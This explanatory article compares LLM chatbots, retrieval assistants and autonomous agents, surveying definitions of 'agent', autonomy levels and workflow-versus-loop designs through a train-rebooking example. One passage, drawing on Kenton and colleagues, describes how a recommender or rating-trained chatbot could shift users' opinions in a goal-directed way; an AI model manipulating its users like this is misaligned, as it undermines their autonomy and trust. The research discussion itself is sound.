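# Autonomous Language-Model Agents and Interactive Assistants: Where the Line Falls and How Autonomy Is Graded

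## Chatbots, retrieval assistants and agents: what is being compared

In current artificial intelligence, an autonomous agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, with little or no help from the person who set the goal. An interactive assistant answers questions, looks things up or makes suggestions, and leaves the next step to the user. Both are now usually built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Since they share that component, the difference between them must lie in the software around the model, what that software can access, and how much the user still has to do. Specialists disagree about which of these matters most and how much of it makes a system an agent.

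### How a text predictor comes to act

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and returns text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides a prompt into standing instructions, information about the circumstances (such as the dialogue so far) and the task itself. A turn is one message from the user together with everything the system does before it hands control back. A chat feels continuous because the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one. To provide memory between sessions, the software stores notes or old messages outside the model and inserts them into later prompts.

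A model's training data ends at a certain date and does not normally include material such as a company's internal files. Retrieval gives the model access to this missing information. In the simplest version, as Weber describes it, a program splits a collection of documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the nearest chunks and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The model plays no part in the search. In a more recent version, agentic retrieval, the model chooses what to search for and can search again after reading the results.

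None of this changes anything outside the conversation. As Weber puts it, "An LLM cannot act; it can only produce text." Tool calls get around this limit, and OpenAI's developer tutorial *Building agents* describes how they work. The developer gives the model a list of functions and the values each one needs. The model can then output the name of a function with the values filled in. An ordinary program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next output from the updated conversation. The function may search the web, run code, send a message or click the mouse. For a click, the model outputs a position on the screen, and the program clicks there and sends back a screenshot.

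Engineers call the program around a model a scaffold or a harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, tracks its state and produces effects outside itself. Usage varies even within one company. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the tools as part of the harness, but the company's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published a week later, lists them separately and uses "harness" only for instructions and guardrails.

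A scaffold can be quite simple. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, describe how small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI added a little software to an LLM in 2023 and gave it goals instead of questions. Those early agents mostly got stuck, but they showed that the step from generating text to taking actions was smaller than many people had assumed.

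The last component of an agent is a loop in which the model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks again. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual stopping conditions: the model replies without a tool call, it calls a tool that marks the final output, an error occurs, or the loop reaches a maximum number of turns. One of the guide's code samples sends the loop a question about the capital of the United States. If the model answers without calling a tool, as it can here, the loop ends after one pass and the user gets the same answer a chatbot would have given.

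The word "agent" describes a whole system better than a model, because the same model can be part of both an assistant and an agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, make this distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

### One booking, four systems

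Suppose a traveller holds a ticket for the 17:40 train on Friday and would like to go earlier and pay less.

A chatbot without tools can explain that such changes usually involve logging in, opening the booking, looking for a "change" option and checking the fee. It has no access to Friday's timetable and cannot tell whether the 15:10 still has seats. The traveller carries out every step, and wrong advice has no effect until the traveller follows it.

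A retrieval assistant fetches the train operator's timetable and fare rules and answers from them. It might report that two earlier trains run, that one costs less, and that this type of ticket allows a change for a small fee. The assistant does not change the booking, and the traveller can check its answer against the source documents.

The third system can also open the traveller's account. It finds the booking, selects the 15:10, fills in the form and stops at the confirmation button. The railway's records do change with this system, but only after the traveller clicks the button. Weber's survey found that software vendors tend to use "copilot" for products roughly like this, which operate a host application while the user confirms each step.

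The traveller writes the agent one sentence and turns to something else. The agent searches, finds that the cheapest early train has sold out, tries the next one, compares the change fee with the saving, rebooks, pays and reports the new time and price. It may still ask the traveller a question. In an example from Anthropic, Claude is filing travel expenses when the company's system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. Claude does not have the limit, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

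| System | Information it reaches | Who chooses the steps | Effect on the booking | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Training data and the conversation | The traveller | None | Everything except the explaining |
| Retrieval assistant | Also the timetable and fare rules | The traveller; for the searches, a program or the model | None | Picks a train and makes the change |
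| Form-filling assistant | Also the traveller's own booking | A script or the model, up to the last step | A change, after a click | Checks the form and clicks |
| Agent | Also the results of its own attempts | The model | A change, without a further click | States the goal and reads the report |

A system can rank higher than another in one column and lower in a different one. A retrieval assistant that writes ten searches, each based on the results of the one before, chooses more steps than a form-filler that follows a script, but only the form-filler can change a booking. The form-filler and the agent may run on the same model with the same tools and differ only in one setting, which controls whether the scaffold waits for a click before it continues.

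Product names don't help much in classifying a system. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, separates agents from chatbots because chatbots lack tool calls and lasting memory. That was a fair description of the first chat products, but Weber notes that current ones often let the model decide when to use a tool. A product with a chat window may therefore contain any of the four systems above.

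### The companies' definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic both decline to call a plain question-answering chatbot an agent. Their current wordings differ on what has to be added.

OpenAI tells developers that an agent is a system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools "to take action on the user's behalf". A system that only answers questions does not qualify, but one that connects to other systems and acts on the user's input does. In April 2026, Anthropic defined an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" in accomplishing a task, rather than following fixed steps as a scripted system would. OpenAI's definition depends on whether the system acts for the user, while Anthropic's depends on whether the model decides how to do the task.

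The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a rebooking service uses a model only to read the date and destination from the traveller's message, and a fixed program does the rest. The service meets OpenAI's wording because it acts on the traveller's behalf, but it fails Anthropic's test because the model directs nothing. On a natural reading, the retrieval assistant that composes its own searches passes Anthropic's test because it directs its own tool use, but fails OpenAI's because it only gives the traveller an answer.

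Neither company keeps to one wording. OpenAI's practical guide defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes applications in which the LLM does not control the sequence of steps. That would rule out the fixed rebooking service that the tutorial seems to count as an agent. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* gives another definition, in which the system can "plan, decide, and act independently" within limits that people set.

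Anthropic's April wording stays close to that of its *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which distinguished agents from workflows, systems in which prewritten code fixes the order of steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its products, acknowledges that no agreed definition exists and uses a looser one, counting as an agent any AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". Anthropic chose this definition partly for a practical reason: it can observe individual tool calls in its customers' traffic, but it often cannot see how those customers have built the systems that make them.

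Definitions vary even more outside the two companies. Weber uses a deliberately minimal one, under which an agent is any component that takes a prompt and gives a response, with or without tools, so all four booking systems contain an agent. The last two would probably count as agents under OpenAI's tutorial. Bengio and colleagues require that the system pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses almost the same phrase. Only the fourth system meets that requirement. *ASTELD* also requires memory that persists across interactions, so none of the four qualifies if the fourth keeps no memory of the traveller after the job is done.

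In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's article of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison objected less to the number of definitions of "agent" than to people assuming that everyone else shares theirs.

### What depends on the answer

The distinction matters in testing. An examiner can grade the chatbot by reading its reply, but grading the agent means checking the booking itself and probably the steps the agent took, since an agent that cancels the old ticket before securing the new seat has taken a risk even if the rebooking succeeds. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers use "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue a long objective independently and systems that adapt over time. Each kind needs different tests, so scores for "agents" are hard to compare across them.

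How "agent" is defined can also affect legal duties. The EU's AI Act does not define the term, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes, though its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) warns that if regulators reserve the term for the most autonomous systems, the duties attached to it will not cover simpler systems that already call tools in a loop.

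The most ordinary use of the distinction is in setting permissions. An agent "does not merely describe an action but takes it" (*The Law of Stop*, 2026), so somebody has to decide beforehand which actions it may take. OpenAI's practical guide advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can only read or also write, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A timetable search would be rated low and a payment high. Anthropic lets users of its apps set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A traveller could let the system read timetables freely but require approval for any payment. The same system would then work as an agent when it searches and as an assistant when it pays.

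Not knowing which kind of system they are using affects how people use it. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the system would go with it.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes between autonomy, agency and capability, although much writing on agents uses "autonomy" and "agency" as synonyms.

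They define autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to mean any impetus for action, which lets them set aside whether a machine can truly intend anything. A software system's agency depends largely on the tools it has for carrying out its intentions. Capability is how well the system performs, which developers usually measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

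Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it can do almost nothing, but its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, which has more agency and less autonomy. In the train booking example, removing the payment tool lowers the agent's agency, while requiring a click before every payment lowers its autonomy but leaves its tools in place. Neither change affects how well the model compares fares.

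Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can give an agent more or less of it with the same model and tools. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator down to observer. Anthropic studied how its own coding agent was used and concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice, which would not be the case if autonomy simply followed from capability.

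Autonomy can't be fully separated from capability, because capability limits how much autonomy is sensible. Feng and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that capabilities may influence autonomy. At the May 2024 workshop on which their report is based, Toner and colleagues asked an early agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. The agent had the tools and the freedom to act but lacked the competence to use them, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

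The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues define it in a way that lets a system be highly autonomous without choosing anything of consequence, as the calculator agent shows. A script that runs unattended every night would presumably score high as well. Weber uses the word to mean the degree of control that a system leaves to the model. If a fixed program feeds the calculator agent its sums one after another, the agent is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition but hardly autonomous by Weber's.

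## What "agent" means, and what it is contrasted with

Computer scientists disagreed about what "agent" meant long before language models. Lassiter and Bent trace the word's inconsistent use back to the 1970s. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of agent research, repeats computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers generally. Definitions differ partly because researchers wanted to distinguish agents from different things: ordinary programs, tools that leave the acting to a person, or objects that only appear to have goals.

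The English word "agent" also has two common meanings, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission, as Franklin and Graesser point out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). OpenAI's phrase "on the user's behalf" uses the second meaning. Franklin and Graesser treat acting as the more basic idea, since nobody can act for another without acting.

### Agents and ordinary programs

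In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as any system that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings with sensors and acting on them with effectors, such as a robot's motors or a program's output. They apply this definition even to a clock, a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, and to a calculator's square-root function, a simple agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. Their list of agent types also includes an English tutor that reads typed words and prints exercises and corrections. A plain chatbot works in much the same way as the tutor, so it is also an agent by this definition.

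Franklin and Graesser object that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig would probably accept this, because they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that treating a pocket calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

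The dispute is largely about whether producing output counts as acting. The later edition lists displaying something on a screen among a software agent's actions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not usually regard image classifiers as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. A chatbot also makes predictions, about how a text continues, but its replies can persuade someone to do something, which a label on a photograph rarely does.

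Wooldridge and Jennings ask for more. Under what they call the weak notion of agency, an agent has four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there;
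- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal and does not merely respond.

They also describe a stronger notion, common in AI research at the time, which further requires engineers either to build the system out of concepts normally applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation, or to think of it in those terms. This doesn't help much with current systems, because developers do not normally program an LLM assistant as a list of beliefs and intentions, but anyone can think of it that way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) drops the requirement of humanlike mental states. Its example is a robot that crosses a room and does complicated things there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

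Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent in a way meant to exclude ordinary programs. The agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, which may come from a designer, and its actions affect what it senses later. They add that no other entity should have to feed the agent its input or interpret and use its output. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". An ordinary spell checker is excluded for the same reasons, though one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes on the fly might qualify.

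The table applies these conditions to a thermostat, a chatbot without tools, a retrieval assistant and a coding agent. The coding agent receives a request to fix a faulty program, then edits the files and runs the tests until they pass. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Definition | Condition | Thermostat | Plain chatbot | Retrieval assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and effectors | Perceives | Yes | Yes, typed text | Yes, text and documents | Yes, files and test results |
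| | Acts | Yes | Yes, if displaying text counts | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Weak notion | Autonomy | Yes | Only while it writes a reply | Only while it searches and replies | Yes, during the task |
| | Social ability | No | Yes, with the user | Yes, with the user | Yes, with the user |
| | Reactivity | Yes | Yes, to messages | Yes, to messages | Yes |
| | Pro-activeness | No | Hardly | A little, if the model chooses the searches | Yes |
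| Agent or program | Needs nobody to feed it or use its output | Yes | No | No | Yes, after the request |
| | Runs over time | Yes | No, it stops after each reply | No, it stops after each answer | Yes, until the task ends |
| | Has an agenda | Yes, from its designer | Debatable | Debatable | Yes, from the user |
| | Affects what it senses later | Yes, the room warms up | Only through the user | Yes, if it chooses new searches from old results | Yes |

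All three definitions include the coding agent. Russell and Norvig's also includes the thermostat and the chatbot, so it cannot separate an agent from an assistant. Franklin and Graesser's includes the thermostat and probably excludes the chatbot, although the chatbot is far more capable. They accept that thermostats and even bacteria count as agents, and concede that the class is too large to be useful without further restrictions. The weak notion excludes the thermostat because it lacks social ability and initiative, and the chatbot mainly because it lacks initiative.

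Wooldridge later gave a broader definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, which requires only that an agent act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. Thermostats meet this definition, as does a small program that watches a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. Reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability distinguish intelligent agents from other agents.

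Wooldridge explains in the same chapter why pro-activeness is harder to achieve than it sounds. Any procedure has a goal, which is the result it should produce if its starting assumptions hold. If an assumption fails while the procedure is running, it carries on regardless or crashes. For example, a rebooking script that always selects the 15:10 breaks when the 15:10 sells out. Wooldridge wants a system that pursues its goal systematically but drops a plan that can no longer work, without reacting to so many events that it never finishes anything. The coding agent tries to do this when it reads an error message and decides whether to patch its approach or abandon it. A chatbot rarely has to make that decision because its job ends with the reply.

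Russell and Norvig also use "autonomy" in their own sense, to mean the extent to which a system's own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. If a manufacturer knew that a clock's owner would fly to Australia on a certain day and built in the time change, the clock would show the right time, but the credit would belong to the manufacturer. By this measure, a coding agent that changes its plan after a failed test is more autonomous than one that follows the same plan whatever happens, even if neither consults a person.

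### Agents and tools

The contrast between agents and tools comes from a debate about the safety of very capable AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. One objection, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than Karnofsky does but has no "utility", or score for outcomes, that it tries to maximise. It computes and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

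Karnofsky thought developers could easily set up existing software to work this way. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each. The calculation is the same in both modes, and only the use of the result differs. In the train example, the retrieval assistant and a chatbot without tools are both tools in Karnofsky's sense, because the traveller makes every change to the booking.

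Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", a system that gives people plans and does not modify itself. The new name draws attention to the quality of the plan. A driver can judge a route on a map at a glance, but someone given a plan too complicated to check must either follow it on trust, so their approval adds little protection, or leave it unused.

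The best-known argument that tools will not stay tools is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Despite the title, it is mostly about incentives and training, and it has two main premises:

1. Agents are worth more to their users. A person who has to approve and carry out every step is slow and expensive, so people who let the system act will outcompete people who do not.
2. Agents also become more intelligent. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up, and these choices improve its answers.

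If both premises hold, a rule that everyone should build only tools puts those who obey it at a double disadvantage.

Developers of chat products have behaved much as the economic premise predicts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list several launches from 2024: Microsoft announced autonomous agents in its Copilot Studio, Anthropic released a model that could read screenshots and move a cursor, and Salesforce set a goal of a billion agents by the end of 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes the trend to business sense and user demand. The website campaigns against superintelligence, and Salesforce's goal doesn't show how many agents it sold. Still, products have clearly moved in this direction, and chat applications that once only replied now often search, run code and operate other software.

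However, tools have not disappeared. The same products still let users require approval for actions such as payments. The premise is most convincing where avoiding mistakes matters less than saving a person's time. Elsewhere, a tool that waits for approval can be more useful than an agent that acts without it.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it got better as they removed human input. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a 2022 study by Zelikman and colleagues in which language models reasoned better after training on their own successful attempts. Both systems learned partly from the results of their own actions. But developers build today's agents on models that first learned to predict a huge body of text, most of which the models did not select. Much of an agent's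 ability therefore comes from the passive kind of learning that Branwen expected to be outcompeted.

The learning premise also does not fully support the conclusion. A retrieval assistant that chooses its own searches gets some of the benefits Branwen describes without making the booking. Choosing training examples or search terms is very different from having write access to someone's account. The learning premise gives developers a reason to let models choose their own steps, but only the economic premise gives them a reason to let models change things in the world.

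A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. For example, a traveller who asks a capable chatbot for the quickest way to change a ticket might reasonably be told to give it access to their account. The traveller can refuse, so the argument shows only that a tool giving good advice may recommend being run as an agent, not that it will act on its own.

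### Agents and things described as if they had goals

People explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and wants, as in "Janine took an umbrella because she believed it would rain." The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way an "intentional system", and Wooldridge and Jennings build their theory of agents on this idea. Someone who predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them is taking the intentional stance. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which relies on the system's physical properties, and the design stance, which relies on how it was designed to operate.

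Almost anything can be described this way. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on a light switch, which one can coherently treat as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. Shoham objects that this "does not buy us anything", because a simpler mechanical explanation is available. But nobody would use a computer's technical drawings, even complete ones, to explain why a menu opens after a click. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance, although they leave open whether something more is needed.

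A chatbot with no tools does well on this test. Its developers have every number in the model but cannot feasibly work out its next reply from them by hand. "It predicts text" accurately describes its design but gives little idea of how it will answer a question about ticket changes. An observer can predict the answer much better by assuming that the chatbot wants to help the traveller and believes the fee may exceed the saving. Under the intentional stance, the chatbot therefore counts as an agent even if it does nothing outside the conversation. The result also depends on the observer, since people need the stance less as they learn more about how a system works.

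Later researchers looked for an experimental test. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) matches Dennett's physical stance to causal graphs, which show what affects what, and his intentional stance to influence diagrams, which also mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the things those decisions serve. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to find out from experiments which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe does not fit, because it would stay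 the same if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. Because of ice on the floor, it ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

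*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds 30% of the time, so the mouse should choose right. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1 and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this. Choosing right then succeeds 30% of the time, and a mouse that is after the cheese switches to left. It also switches if the experimenter leaves the cheese in place and makes the ice so slippery that *p* = 0.25. A clockwork mouse that always runs right behaves the same way in the original set-up, but it does not switch in either experiment.

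A further experiment shows that the mouse's goal is cheese and that its position matters only as a means of getting it. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it stands, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities, given enough experiments of this kind and assumptions that include agents always choosing the best available policy.

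Unlike Franklin and Graesser, they do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because an existing thermostat would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. Likewise, in most systems that developers train by reward and then freeze, the training process adapts but the finished policy does not.

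Kenton and colleagues do not discuss chatbots, but their test can be applied to one. Suppose the railway redesigns its website so that the "change" option now cancels the ticket. A chatbot with no tools keeps recommending that option because it cannot discover the redesign itself, and in this it resembles the thermostat. If the traveller tells it what happened, its advice changes. Kenton and colleagues accept that a person can learn of a change through ordinary language, so one could say that the chatbot has adapted. One could also say that its policy is the fixed relation between prompts and replies, and that only the prompt changed. The same question applies to a rebooking agent's policy, but the agent can read the cancellation notice itself and try something else, while the chatbot depends on the user to report that its advice now has different effects.

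Another of their examples is relevant to tool AI. In 2021, Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to shift people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this can fail. If designers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommended content changes the user model, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system then influences opinions in a goal-directed way, although it only displays content and people do all the clicking. A chatbot trained on users' ratings could presumably influence its users in a similar way.

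Their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point. They start from four conditions for agency, which they take largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes:

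- *A boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- *Being the source of its own actions.* This depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues had noted.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Any behaviour at all fits a reward of zero for everything, because every choice is then equally good. An observer needs some further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
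- *Adaptation to its inputs.* A system that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change of output counts, and does not if only a change in the rule counts.

A set of such choices is a reference frame, and a system has or lacks agency only relative to one. Franklin and Graesser made a narrower version of this claim in 1996, when they wrote that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

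For a chatbot without tools, an observer can make each of the four choices in more than one way. The boundary can enclose the model alone or the model and the traveller, who together can rebook a train. The source of the reply may be the model or the person who typed the question. The goal may be to help the traveller or merely to continue the text. Finally, the observer can consider the replies, which vary with the prompt, or the trained model, which stays fixed.

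Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some frames are more useful than others for a given purpose. They leave how to choose a frame to further research and mention predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, as a possible standard. Even without a standard, stating the frame can settle some disagreements. Two people arguing about whether a chatbot is an agent may find that one means the trained model and the other means the model together with the person who carries out its advice.

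## Who chooses the next step: fixed workflows and model-directed loops

Engineers who build these systems mostly classify them by whether prewritten code or the model decides the next step, rather than by goals and beliefs. Anthropic uses this test to distinguish workflows from agents.

In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic groups both kinds under the name "agentic systems" and describes five sorts of workflow:

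- *Prompt chaining.* Each model call works on the output of the one before, and code can check the result in between.
- *Routing.* A model sorts the input into a category, and code sends it to the steps written for that category.
- *Parallelisation.* Several model calls work at once, on different parts of a task or on the same task, and code combines their answers.
- *Orchestrator and workers.* One model splits a task into parts, hands them to other model calls and combines the results.
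- *Evaluator and optimiser.* One model call writes a draft and another criticises it, in a loop.

An agent chooses its next step as it works instead of following a path fixed in code. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. For many applications Anthropic recommends neither, because a single model call with retrieval and a few examples is usually enough.

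At an Anthropic developer conference in May 2025, the company's Hannah Moran gave a shorter definition, "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Willison (2025) reported the remark with some relief, because speakers had used the word all day without defining it. Four months later, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) added a purpose: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison had once collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a model sorted into 13 groups.

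Willison takes "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. The goal can come from a user or, in products such as Claude Code, from another model. An agent also does not need the lasting memory that *ASTELD* requires. The record of earlier tool calls already serves as short-term memory, and a developer can add long-term memory as another tool.

Researchers have taken up the loop definition too. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. But Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, reserve "LLM agent" for components that carry out one assigned task, such as converting a file format. They put the loop, and therefore what Willison calls an LLM agent, under "agentic AI".

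### Three programs for changing a ticket

A developer could write the train-changing service in at least three ways. In the pseudocode below, `model(...)` sends text to the language model and returns its output. A ◄ marks each line whose place in the sequence the model controls.

The first version is a fixed chain:

```
details = model("Extract the route, date and booking number", message)
booking = read_booking(details)
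trains  = search_timetable(details, before = booking.departure)
best    = cheapest(trains)
if best.price + change_fee(booking) < booking.price:
    rebook(booking, best)
send(model("Tell the traveller the outcome", booking, best))
```

No line is marked. The model can still cause a wrong booking by misreading the date, but it cannot skip the fee check or search a second time.

The second version is a router:

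```
kind = model("Is this a change, a refund or a question?", message)
if kind == "change":
    run_change_chain(message)          ◄
elif kind == "refund":
    run_refund_chain(message)          ◄
else:
    answer_from_fare_rules(message)    ◄
```

Here the model makes one choice, and prewritten code takes over again.

The third version is an open loop:

```
tools   = [read_booking, search_timetable, look_up_fee, rebook, ask_traveller]
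history = [message]
repeat at most 20 times:
    action = model("Choose a tool and its inputs, or finish", history, tools)
    if action is "finish":
        stop                           ◄
    result  = run(action)              ◄
    history = history + [action, result]
```

The lines of the loop run in the same order on every pass, but the model chooses which of the five tools `run(action)` calls and when to stop. The developer still wrote the list of tools and set the limit of 20 passes, which is the default in smolagents, Hugging Face's software library for building agents.

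A tester has two outcomes to check in the chain, which either rebooks or does not, and three branches in the router. A loop that uses all 20 passes can produce about 95 trillion different sequences of tool names (5 to the power of 20), and many more if the tools' inputs are counted too. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a way to analyse agent programs without running them. Because so many sequences are possible, it maps how prompts, memory and tools depend on one another rather than trying to predict one sequence of calls.

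### Degrees of control

Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a page in the smolagents documentation, defines agents as "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow". It treats that control as a matter of degree and gives each kind of program up to three stars. The last column below applies these grades to the train example.

| Stars | What the model's output controls | Name | Train example |
|---|---|---|---|
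| 0 | Nothing in the program's flow | Simple processor | Writes the message that reports the outcome |
| 1 | A choice between branches | Router | Sorts the request as a change, refund or question |
| 2 | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Tool call | Picks the timetable search and fills in Friday |
| 2 | Whether the program continues | Multi-step agent | Searches until it finds a suitable train, then rebooks |
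| 3 | Whether another agentic workflow starts | Multi-agent | Starts a second agent to study the refund rules |
| 3 | Code that the model writes itself | Code agent | Writes and runs a script to compare every fare and fee |

The table shows that "who chooses the next step" is ambiguous. A model may control the branch, the tool, the inputs, the stopping point or some mixture of these, and engineers draw the line in different places. In Anthropic's orchestrator pattern, the model chooses the subtasks, and in one example of its evaluator pattern, the model decides whether further searches are worthwhile. Anthropic classifies both patterns as workflows, but on Hugging Face's scale a model that controls whether the program continues is already a multi-step agent. The stars are only a rough ranking, since Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* reproduces the table with three stars for the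 multi-step agent instead of two.

Weber's October 2026 classification distinguishes systems by the number of model calls a task takes, which is easier to count. A plain chat or simple retrieval assistant makes one call. A copilot makes two, one to recognise the request and one to carry it out. A workflow makes as many as its process prescribes, while in a coding agent the model determines the number. Weber also records where the user can intervene. Chat users check each answer and copilot users check the result of each action, but users of coding agents see only the final result.

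The survey covers seven forms of application and draws on 22 systems. Weber classified the systems alone, largely from vendors' descriptions. The survey cannot show how common each form is, but it suggests that vendors' switch from the label "copilot" to "agent" reflected a real change from single steps that the user confirms to longer sequences that the model plans.

Inside companies, the label "agent" is less reliable. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or piloted systems they called agents. Sixteen of the 20 systems followed structured workflows. One of these, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order of the stages. Only one team let its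 agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

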